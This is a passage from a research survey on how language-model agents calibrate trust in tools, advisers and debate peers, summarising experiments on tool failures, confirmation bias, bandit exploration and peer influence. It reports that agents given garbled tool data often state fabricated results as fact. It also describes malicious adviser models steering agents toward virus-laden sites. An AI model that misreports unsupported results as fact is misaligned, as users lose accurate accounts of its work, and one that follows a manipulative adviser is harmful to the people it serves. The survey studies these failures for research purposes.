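Expecting change doesn't explain Sonnet's behaviour. The fixed-rate agent's trust initially falls to 32% after two failures in a row, but never below 40% when the failures are spread apart. The agent then recovers, and by the end of the run the failure in game 5 matters more because it is more recent. Averaged over the games in which D was right, the agent's trust is almost the same in both cases (67% and 65%), whereas Sonnet's share of checks aimed at D was more than twice as high after adjacent failures. A more sophisticated agent, which assumes that D has good spells (right 95% of the time) and bad spells (right 25% of the time) with a one-in-ten chance of switching after each game, doesn't explain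 it either, because the three schedules come out in the same order as for the fixed-rate agent.

The agent with a prior-trust asymmetry matches the order of Opus's results. After two early failures, its trust in D is low and then rises too little when D is right. After three early successes, its trust falls too little when D fails. Opus showed the same pattern in the last three games, aiming 55% of its checks at D if the failures had come in games 1 and 2, but only 39% if they had come in games 4 and 5, although the later failures were more recent. Chen calls this a first-impression effect.

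GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, aiming a larger share of their checks at D after the later failures than after the early ones. In the last three games, the share was 92% compared with 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% compared with 21% for Gemini. An agent with a fixed learning rate would also be more suspicious after the later failures, so these models may just be giving recent outcomes more weight.

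The comparisons are uncertain because each figure comes from only ten runs, and Chen doesn't report margins of error for differences between the schedules. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than two checks per game when D was unreliable, so the gap between 82% and 92% may be only about half a dozen checks.

The models also may not have received the same evidence under each schedule, because nobody announced D's failures. After three good games, Opus was probably checking D less, so it was less likely to catch a wrong answer directly. It would then learn of the failure from a volunteer's death, which casts suspicion on everyone, and would spread its checks more widely. A smaller share of its checks would then go to D, even if Opus had no loyalty to D. This would also explain why Opus made more checks in total after the later failures (2.51 per game, compared with 2.23 after the early ones).

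After the spread failures, Sonnet aimed 23.7% of its checks at D, about the same share as after a single failure in game 1. A similar explanation is possible, since Sonnet may never have traced the failure in game 5 to D.

Chen suggests another explanation. After two failures in a row, the agents may be more likely to write "D is unreliable" in the summary they carry forward. An agent that reads this verdict before every game could stay suspicious for a long time even if it weighs each new outcome fairly. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by announcing D's result after each game and replacing the summary with a complete log. If Opus still forgave the later failures more readily, that would be much stronger evidence of a prior-trust asymmetry.

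### Whether models react by the right amount

Models that checked less generally scored higher in Chen's game. GPT-5.1 had the best score in all six conditions, from 3.80 out of four coins with a reliable D to 2.60 after three failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, between 0.69 and 1.17, and 99% of its agents' deaths occurred in rounds where nobody volunteered. The ranking of the other models depended on D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable (3.79) but fell to 1.92 when D failed in games 1 and 2, while Sonnet only fell from 3.08 to 2.71. These scores reflect the rules of one game and don't measure how much checking D deserved.

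In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job or pay for a backup. They told the model in the prompt how the partner behaves, including any changes in its reliability, and what each action and error costs. They also calculated the best action for every situation. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in all three decisions in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

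Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of matched histories, and in most pairs the two histories called for different decisions. Sonnet 5 changed its decision exactly when it should have, but both decisions were the best available in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a contract with performance incentives if it failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much both times. They picked the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract, which gives even more protection, after a failure.

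A model can also make a bad decision from a good estimate. For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to the partner's possible states. Given these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Inferring Luna's trust from its choices alone would therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Failures nobody announces

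At least one recent model can therefore respond almost perfectly to a partner's successes and failures when the prompt explains the rules. But tools often fail without warning, and an agent can't lower its trust in a tool because of a failure it doesn't notice.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran agents through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and made a tool fail once in each test run. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. The tool returned an error message in some runs and a plausible wrong value in others, such as a list with one item missing or a number off by 20% to 60%.

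Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the detections were probably false alarms. Kraishan judged this from what the agents wrote, so the figures leave out any doubts they didn't express. Asking two of the models to check every result didn't help. They flagged 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

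Detection this poor would make it hard to learn which tools deserve trust. Suppose an agent counts a result as a failure whenever it thinks something is wrong, and has the detection and false-alarm rates that Kraishan found for wrong values. It would rate a tool that is right 95% of the time as 72% reliable, and one that is right 70% of the time as 64% reliable. Even if the agent updated without bias, it would estimate a difference of 8 percentage points when the real difference is 25.

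Agents also rarely recheck suspect data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with tools that failed in nine ways. When a tool kept returning incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Of those runs, 27.8% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. One agent, for example, received only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool denied permission, by contrast, agents reported that they couldn't complete the task or gave no result in 78.1% of runs.

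The fault was persistent, so repeating the call wouldn't have fixed the data. But each task had another route to the right answer, which an agent that suspected the tool could have looked for. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, also found that agents' recovery rate fell by around 37% when a failure was hidden in plausible output. They attribute the drop to too much trust in the tools.

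It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing the agents' written reasoning raised the share of runs with false answers by 8.3 percentage points. But in Kraishan's experiment, models with extended reasoning flagged problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Reasoning may therefore help agents work around a fault without making them more likely to mention it.

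Even when a tool obviously fails, an agent can't tell from the failure alone how much less to trust it. A timeout is weak evidence about whether the tool's answers are accurate, and retrying is often sensible. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. After the first failed call, models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases. Neither retrying nor switching tools was clearly linked to higher accuracy, because the right choice depended on the fault.

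Tian and colleagues then had five models retry 200 of the tasks. A short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised success rates by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without an explanation raised them by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The models could often work with a faulty tool once they understood the fault. Without a diagnosis, they had no good basis for deciding whether to distrust the tool, use it differently or call it again.

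### Whether agents become warier during a task

An agent that doesn't notice one false result might still become suspicious if a tool keeps returning them. *Don't Blindly Trust It* tested this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. Agents had up to eight steps to search and answer. Some got genuine results, some got no evidence, and some got paragraphs from the wrong pages on every search. The scores measure how closely the agents' answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

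| Model | Wrong pages | No evidence | Genuine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

Qwen could have scored about 22 and GPT-4o about 53 if they had stopped using the useless search tool partway through and answered from their own knowledge. Both scored far lower, so neither reduced its trust in the tool enough, or soon enough, to abandon it. Some agents may have kept searching until they ran out of steps rather than accepting the wrong pages, but they still failed to abandon a bad source. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

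When only the first search went wrong and later ones returned genuine results, Qwen scored 39.1, most of the way back to 44.8. This doesn't show that Qwen quickly regained trust in the search tool, because an agent that never noticed the bad result would recover in the same way. In another test, a bad first result alone caused much of the drop in Qwen's performance. GPT-4o handled a single bad result much better, but it also failed when the bad results continued.

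Qwen wrote more and hedged more when the tool's results were misleading, but this didn't mean it trusted the tool less. Hedging at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. Yang and colleagues likewise found that agents often made more tool calls when given false results, but still adopted those results. Losing trust in a tool helps only if the agent has something better to rely on. When a filter removed nearly all the misleading results, Qwen improved only a little, because it often couldn't answer correctly on its own.

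More recent models do badly when an adviser repeatedly misleads them. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, look for a safe download among real websites, some of which led to viruses. At every step, another model suggested where to go next. On average, the six models succeeded 79.2% of the time without advice, 83.3% with good advice and 29.2% with bad advice. There were only four such tasks, so these figures are rough.

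The agents could recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated bad suggestions −0.62 on average and good ones +0.05. They may still have become wary too late, because a single click on the wrong site could end the task before an agent had seen enough to distrust its adviser. Robinson and colleagues report only whether agents succeeded, not how often they followed the advice at each step, so their results can't show whether this happened.

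Robinson and colleagues then built software that tracks trust in the adviser explicitly. Trust starts at 0.5. Before each move, a separate call to the model rates the suggested action without seeing the advice. For a rating *v*, the software treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of that rating if the adviser is helpful and (1 − *v*)/2 as the likelihood if it is malicious. It calculates the Bayesian update and moves trust a fraction |*v*|/2 of the way there. For example, a rating of −0.6 would lower trust from 0.5 to 0.2 under Bayes' rule, so the software lowers it by 30% of that distance, to 0.41.

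With this software, success under bad advice rose from 29.2% to 70.8%, but most of the gain probably came from ignoring the adviser rather than learning about it. When the adviser and the agent disagree, the software follows the adviser only if its trust in the adviser exceeds the agent's own success rate, which was above 0.5 for every model. Even for good advice, the average trust rating was too close to zero to pass that threshold, which would also explain why success under good advice fell from 83.3% to 66.7%.

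When Robinson and colleagues replaced the agent's success rate with 0.2, so that it would follow advice at first, the agent succeeded only 4.2% of the time under bad advice. If an adviser's suggestions were all rated −0.6, the agent's trust in that adviser would still be 0.21 after four messages, which is high enough for the agent to follow every suggestion.

The software gets no feedback on whether the advice was right, so it raises or lowers trust according to how far the model's own judgement supports the suggestion. This biases the agent towards advisers who agree with it. An adviser who correctly contradicts a mistaken agent would lose trust each time, as would a source that reports takeovers the model hasn't heard of. Raising the learning rate would make the software drop a bad adviser sooner, but it would also increase the harm from the agent's own mistakes.

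## How agents choose which evidence about a source to gather

An agent can trust a tool too little or too much even if it gives every outcome the right weight, because it partly decides which outcomes it sees. If it stops using a tool after some unlucky early failures, it gets no more results that could restore its trust. It can also miss failures that should lower its trust in a tool because it never checks that tool's results.

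### Fair counting of one-sided evidence

Suppose a search tool is right 80% of the time and an agent's own answers are right 50% of the time. The agent starts with no opinion of the tool, learns after each use whether the tool was right, and keeps using it as long as its trust is at least 50%. One agent in five gets a wrong answer on the first call, lowers its trust to 33% and never calls the tool again. A few more drop it later, when its failures outnumber its successes, bringing the total who give up on it to one in four. The rest learn that it is right 80% of the time. Average trust across all the agents settles at about 69%, although every agent counted the tool's successes and failures correctly.

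Learners who sample an option less after bad results tend to underestimate it, which is known as the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this can happen even if they don't drop the option completely. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two were good on average and only one more if they were bad. The first two samples make up a sixth of the final average after a good start but two thirds after a bad one, so a bad start affects the final estimate more. With payoffs that average zero, 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

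An agent that finds out whether a trusted tool was right only by checking its answers may accept many wrong ones before it catches an error. Suppose the agent checks one answer in ten at random. If the tool's accuracy falls to 60%, each use has a 4% chance of exposing an error (0.1 × 0.4). The agent needs 25 uses on average to catch one, and by then the tool has made about 10 errors. If accuracy falls only to 95%, the agent needs 200 uses on average, and the tool has still made about 10 errors by then.

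One caught error also does little to lower an agent's trust in a tool with a long record. If the agent has seen 95 successes and 5 failures, and the tool then starts failing 40% of the time, the agent needs about 75 more checks before its trust falls to 80%. If it checks one use in ten, the tool will have been used about 750 times by then and made about 300 errors.

Denrell proves that sampling more after good results makes a learner's estimates too low on average, and sampling more after bad results makes them too high. An agent that learns about sources by using them, which it does more after good results, will therefore tend to be too distrustful. An agent that learns by checking sources, and mostly checks those it already suspects, will tend to be too trusting. Several models in Chen's escape-room game checked sources in this way.

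In both cases the agent's updates may have matched the Bayesian benchmark exactly. After one failure and no other evidence, 33% is the right level of trust, and any mistake is in the decision not to gather more evidence. But to an outside observer, lasting trust in one tool and lasting distrust of another look just like a prior-trust asymmetry.

To test whether a language model's lopsided trust comes from the evidence it chose or from how it updates on that evidence, a researcher can let one copy of the model choose its sources, then show the same outcomes to a second copy that made no choices. If both copies end up with the trust that an agent simply counting outcomes would have, the choice of evidence explains the lopsided trust. If the first copy trusts the sources it picked more than the second copy does, it has a choice asymmetry.

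### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would remove the problem, but it takes time and money. The expected value of information is how much knowing a result is expected to lower later costs, before subtracting the fee for the check. In one of Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test lowers expected later costs by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test.

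A result has value only if it could change what the agent does. In another scenario, a partner does a job, and the agent later has to decide whether to give the partner a similar but more important one. Delegating is free but risky, while a backup costs 3.50 and guarantees success. After a success on the first job, which has a 72% chance, the expected loss from delegating the second is 3.18, so the agent should delegate. After a failure it is 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. Without seeing the first result, the agent should also buy the backup. The value of seeing it is therefore

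3.50 − (0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.50) = 0.23

If the backup cost 3.00, the agent should buy it regardless of how the first job turned out. The agent would still learn something about the partner from the result, but that information would have no value because it wouldn't change the decision.

In 74 scenarios, the models could test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worth the money in 42 of these and not in the other 32. In 15 more scenarios, the models could not test either partner, but one way of dividing the work cost slightly more at first and revealed more about the partners, which made it cheaper in the long run.

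| Model | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) | Bought the right test when worthwhile (of 42) | Chose the more informative way of working (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 38 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 33 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 36 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 36 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 42 | 15 |

Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free. This overspending resembles that in the contract scenario, where Sonnet 5 and Gemini also bought too much protection.

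Yet Sonnet 5 almost never gathered information through ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes has a lower expected immediate cost than following one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and it lowers the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 still reserved both routes. In seven pairs of scenarios with the same payoffs, it always made the best first choice when the information came from a paid audit and never when it came from the work itself.

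A model may buy a test because the prompt offers one, so the number of checks it makes is a poor measure of its trust unless researchers compare it with a baseline, as Chen did with memoryless agents. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model. A test has little time to be useful in three rounds, but the same tendency to test might help an agent that was going to use a source hundreds of times.

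How long an agent will use a source also matters when the agent already trusts it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a single decision in which an agent can verify an answer or commit to it, and each verification reduces the eventual reward by a fixed share. Suppose two sources disagree, one of them must be right, and a check would show which one but reduce the reward by 10%. By the paper's logic, the agent should check unless it is more than 90% sure which source is right. This rule is correct for one question, but an agent that applies it to every question will never check a source it trusts at 95%, so it can't discover that the source's accuracy has fallen to 60%.

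Agents keep querying sources they have already judged useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognized that a failing source's results were useless, but they rarely stopped querying and answered, even after judging five results useless. A rule that forced them to stop raised success rates in most of the planned tests, though the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed statistical significance.

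### Testing where a belief could fail

The best-known evidence that people look for confirmation comes from a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12. The rule was any increasing sequence, so these triples always fitted it and couldn't reveal that the guess was too narrow.

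*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested eleven set-ups of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 with and without reasoning, on 80 puzzles of this kind. Each starting triple fitted at least four rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all primes", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether it fitted the hidden rule.

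A test is compatible if it fits the model's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't. If the guess is "all primes", the triple 7, 5, 3 is compatible and would get a "yes" under any of the four rules. The triple 80, 43, 30 is incompatible, and a "yes" to it would refute the guess.

All eleven set-ups made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14, or one incompatible test in every eight, to 0.72. Set-ups with higher ratios generally found the rule more often. However, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so success doesn't depend only on the mix of tests.

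Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With the first, the model had to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. With the second, it had to find two complementary rules at once, so that a "no" for one was a positive example of the other. In the six set-ups that used reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the first prompt improved results a little and the second made them slightly worse. Training Qwen3-8B on its own responses to the first prompt also improved its performance outside this task. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 33% before the training.

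A test that fits a guess can still refute it if the guess is too broad, so choosing such tests isn't always a sign of bias, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. For *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) therefore built 100 games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. The model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". If it guesses "vertebrate", it can discover its mistake only by proposing something that isn't a vertebrate.

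GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, finding the category in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. Among models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were confirming, and no model found the category in more than 41% of games. In a statistical model that also accounted for mistakes in the feedback, each extra 10 percentage points of confirming tests lowered the odds of success by about a third.

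Both experiments measure how models test a belief about a rule, and neither involves trust in a source. But an agent's trust in a source can also cover too many cases or too few. Suppose an agent trusts a tool only for questions about American companies. If the tool is unreliable for young American companies, the agent will discover this by checking the answers it already relies on. If the tool is equally good for Asian companies, the agent has to try the tool where it expects failure to find out. An agent that mostly tests a tool where it expects the tool to work would therefore be more likely to keep unwarranted distrust than unwarranted trust, provided it checks the answers it uses.

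### Searching with an answer in mind

Real searches are less tidy than number puzzles because an agent writes its own queries and picks which results to read. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (November 2026) tracked both steps. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and works, then asked agents questions such as who had written a set of tables. For that question, three firsthand records from the time named the right author, and three later attributions named a wrong one.

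In one condition, the user also named the wrong author, said they believed this was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how this remark affected nine models over about 200 questions each. Contrary evidence means a document that names the right author.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in runs that found contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it |
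|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The remark had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

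The other models went wrong at different stages. The two GPT-5.6 models usually didn't find the contrary documents. When Sol opened one, it never gave the user's wrong answer (0 of 66 runs), so its problem was gathering evidence rather than weighing it. Qwen3-Next usually found contrary documents but didn't open them. MiniMax opened them in most runs and still gave the user's answer in 45% of those runs, compared with 23% when the user suggested nothing.

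Sol's result is striking because the same model was almost perfect at deciding when to buy information in Chu and Huang's scenarios. Their prompt listed the possible tests and what each could reveal, whereas in Xiao and Yu's experiment Sol had to notice that its own queries were one-sided. Sol included the suggested name in 68% of its queries when the user made the remark, and in 15% otherwise. The search tool matched keywords, so those queries returned documents about that person. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether the GPT models preferred supporting evidence or simply copied a name into their queries. A search engine that matches meaning might have returned more of the contrary documents.

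The effect may also reflect deference to the user. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, no model became detectably less accurate. This is only weak evidence against confirmation bias, because the people in question were invented, so the agents had no basis for their guesses and little reason to hold on to them.

Telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 40.0 points for Sol, 30.0 for Luna and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening hardly any more contrary documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used the ones it opened. MiniMax opened more contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate, so gathering balanced evidence doesn't help a model that then weighs it badly.

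Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents abandon an unproductive line of search. They began some runs with ten steps that led to a dead end and others with ten irrelevant steps of similar length. Eight of nine models were less likely to move to a better line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference, so agents don't seem to persist because the earlier choices were their own.

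### Choosing tools as a bandit problem

Choosing between tools is what statisticians call a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent has to balance using the best option so far against learning about the others. If it always picks the option with the highest success rate so far, it can settle permanently on a worse one. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 50%, and an agent tries each once before following this rule. There is a 20% chance that the better model fails its first task and the worse one succeeds. The better model's success rate is then zero, and the worse one's will always stay above zero, so the agent never tries the better model again.

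In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 delegate 50 arithmetic questions, choosing between two peers for each one. The prompt listed both peers' records and warned that a rarely tried peer might deserve more attention. The models still tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one. They did so even when the two peers were equally good, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more.

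A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound, gives each option a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried it. After *t* rounds, an option that the agent has picked *n* times gets the score

success rate + √(log *t* / *n*)

and the agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose that after 20 rounds one peer has been right 11 times out of 18 and the other wrong both times. The first scores 0.61 + 0.41 = 1.02 and the second 0 + 1.22 = 1.22, so the second gets another chance. As *t* grows, the bonus of a neglected option slowly rises, which guarantees that the agent will eventually try it again.

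Choi and colleagues tested how much of this Qwen could do by itself, with one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly picked the worse peer in the last ten rounds of 50% of runs, no better than choosing a peer by coin toss. Putting the formula in the prompt cut this to 23.3%. Giving Qwen the calculated scores cut it to zero, so the model could act on the scores even though it couldn't reliably calculate them.

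Stating an intention to explore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was associated with more novel choices only when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, increasing the randomness of a model's output doesn't solve this, because it changes how the choices look without changing the rigid strategy behind them.

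Developers can instead leave exploration to separate software. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, October 2026) describes a system that selects among 5,172 real tools. For each request, it finds the ten tools whose descriptions fit best and ranks them by a score weighted 75% on fit, 15% on the tool's record and 10% on the quality of its catalogue entry. The record score includes an exploration bonus, and each new call to a tool reduces the weight of that tool's earlier results by 5%, so recent ones count most.

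In a simulation in which 30% of the tools stopped working, a new tool-selection system picked a broken tool 2.9% of the time with feedback and 19.4% of the time without it. An existing method that ignores outcomes picked one 86.2% of the time. Most of the gap between the new system and the existing method therefore has little to do with learning, and the drop from 19.4% to 2.9% is a better measure of what feedback adds.

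A much cruder rule, which permanently excluded any tool after a single failure, avoided broken tools even better. It picked a broken tool 1.9% of the time, but made slightly fewer successful selections overall (80.2% against 82.1%). This rule is an extreme case of the hot stove effect, and it did well because the broken tools in the simulation never recovered. With real tools, a brief outage would be enough to permanently exclude a good one.

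Chen and Liao's system might also be slow to start using a repaired tool again. A tool's exploration bonus changes only when the system calls that tool, whereas under the formula above, an unused tool's bonus grows with time. Reducing the weight of old results every round, whether or not the system used the tool, would fix this.

The system also records only whether a call worked, counting errors and timeouts as failures, so a search tool that promptly returned false dates would keep a perfect record. To catch such a tool, the system would have to check a random share of answers from every tool, even those with good records. Checking one answer in four instead of one in ten would cut the average number of false answers before the first catch from about 10 to about 4.

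## How trust and influence move between models in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. After one or more rounds, the software usually takes the majority answer. Developers hope the models will catch each other's mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up, in which three copies of one model debated for three rounds. In each round, every copy saw the question, its own previous response and the other two responses.

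Models in a debate usually aren't told which of them was right. A model can therefore come to rely more on a peer only because the peer agreed with it, the peer argued well, or other models agreed with the peer. All of these are weaker evidence of reliability than a checked answer. Most debate experiments also start over with each question, so they measure whether a model adopts a peer's answer, not whether it trusts that peer more the next time.

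### Changes of mind without any peers

A model that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it without the debate. To find out how often this happens, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. On nearly all of those questions, each copy answered again in three separate tests: after only reconsidering its answer, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

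In 37% of the 5,200 cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, without seeing anything from its peers. Of the copies that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing their peers' answers without the reasons. The table sorts the changes by the least information from peers that was enough to produce them.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
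|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When the copies simply reconsidered their answers, they corrected 275 more than they spoiled. After seeing their peers' answers, they corrected 54 more than they spoiled, but after seeing their peers' reasons, they spoiled 20 more than they corrected. The last figure covers only copies that had kept their answers in both milder tests, so it doesn't mean that reading reasons did harm overall. On the disputed questions, the copies were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering, 44.5% after seeing their peers' answers and 45.9% after seeing the reasons too.

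When they reconsider alone, some other models change their answers much more or less often than GPT-4o. On disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Researchers who don't measure this could wrongly attribute such changes to the influence of peers.

### What voting already supplies

In Hao's experiment, the improvement in individual answers didn't improve the group's answer. Across all 4,900 questions, a single copy was right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of five copies 76.2%. When the copies reconsidered separately and then voted, they reached 77.35%. A full debate reached the same figure but used 57% more text. About half of the 2.2-point gain over a single copy therefore came from voting and half from reconsidering, and the exchange itself added nothing. Compared with reconsidering separately, the debate made 107 majority answers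 right and another 107 wrong.

Batra and colleagues found slightly more benefit from debate. They tested three small open-weight models, and debate improved on a simple vote by 1.2 percentage points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. But debating copies of a model were 3.1 to 7.4 points more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer than copies that reconsidered separately.

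Models can also express agreement without changing position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions between recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B. Depending on the group, models strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of their peers' messages when told to be friendly, and with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last choice matched its first. The questions had no correct answer, and the models mostly agreed with each other even without instructions about tone, so they had little reason to switch. Even so, counting statements of agreement would have been a poor way to measure influence in these debates.

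### What makes a peer persuasive

A peer's influence comes mostly from its arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B either its peers' answers alone or their reasoning alone, the reasoning shifted its preference about twice as far.

A bad argument can still persuade a model. Hao and colleagues gave models a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time, compared with 78% when it came with generic text that didn't address the question and 87% when it came with a plausible but false explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, the generic text was no more persuasive than asserting that the answer was correct, but the false explanation again worked best.

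Models often change their answer before they write an explanation for the change. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of the cases where a model changed its answer in a debate, it already gave the new answer at this point. The figure was 13% to 35% when models reconsidered without peers. A model's written explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it trusted a peer.

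Models also give extra weight to text labeled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on a model's previous answer and a peer's response without changing the text of either. They separately varied the position of the "own" response in the prompt. Labeling a response as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model chose that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response changed the odds by at most about 3%, so reading order doesn't explain the models' preference for their own view.

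This preference is hard to justify in a debate between copies. The same model wrote all the responses, so a copy's own previous answer is no more likely to be right than a peer's. The models may not have been told that their peers were copies, but they had no evidence that those peers were worse. As in Kumaran's experiment, self-preference could also hide an overreaction to opposing advice.

Models take a peer's reliability into account when the prompt describes it. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the peer's status made almost no difference to Qwen or Llama but multiplied the odds by 2.2 for Gemma. All three trusted a professor with a poor record less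 than a peer with no description.

This seems to conflict with Ravikiran and Vohra's finding that models followed an unspecified expert more readily than a source described as 90% accurate. The wording may explain the difference, since "strong" and "poor" are already judgments, while models have to interpret a percentage. Either way, models get no such record in an ordinary debate.

### Trusted for having agreed

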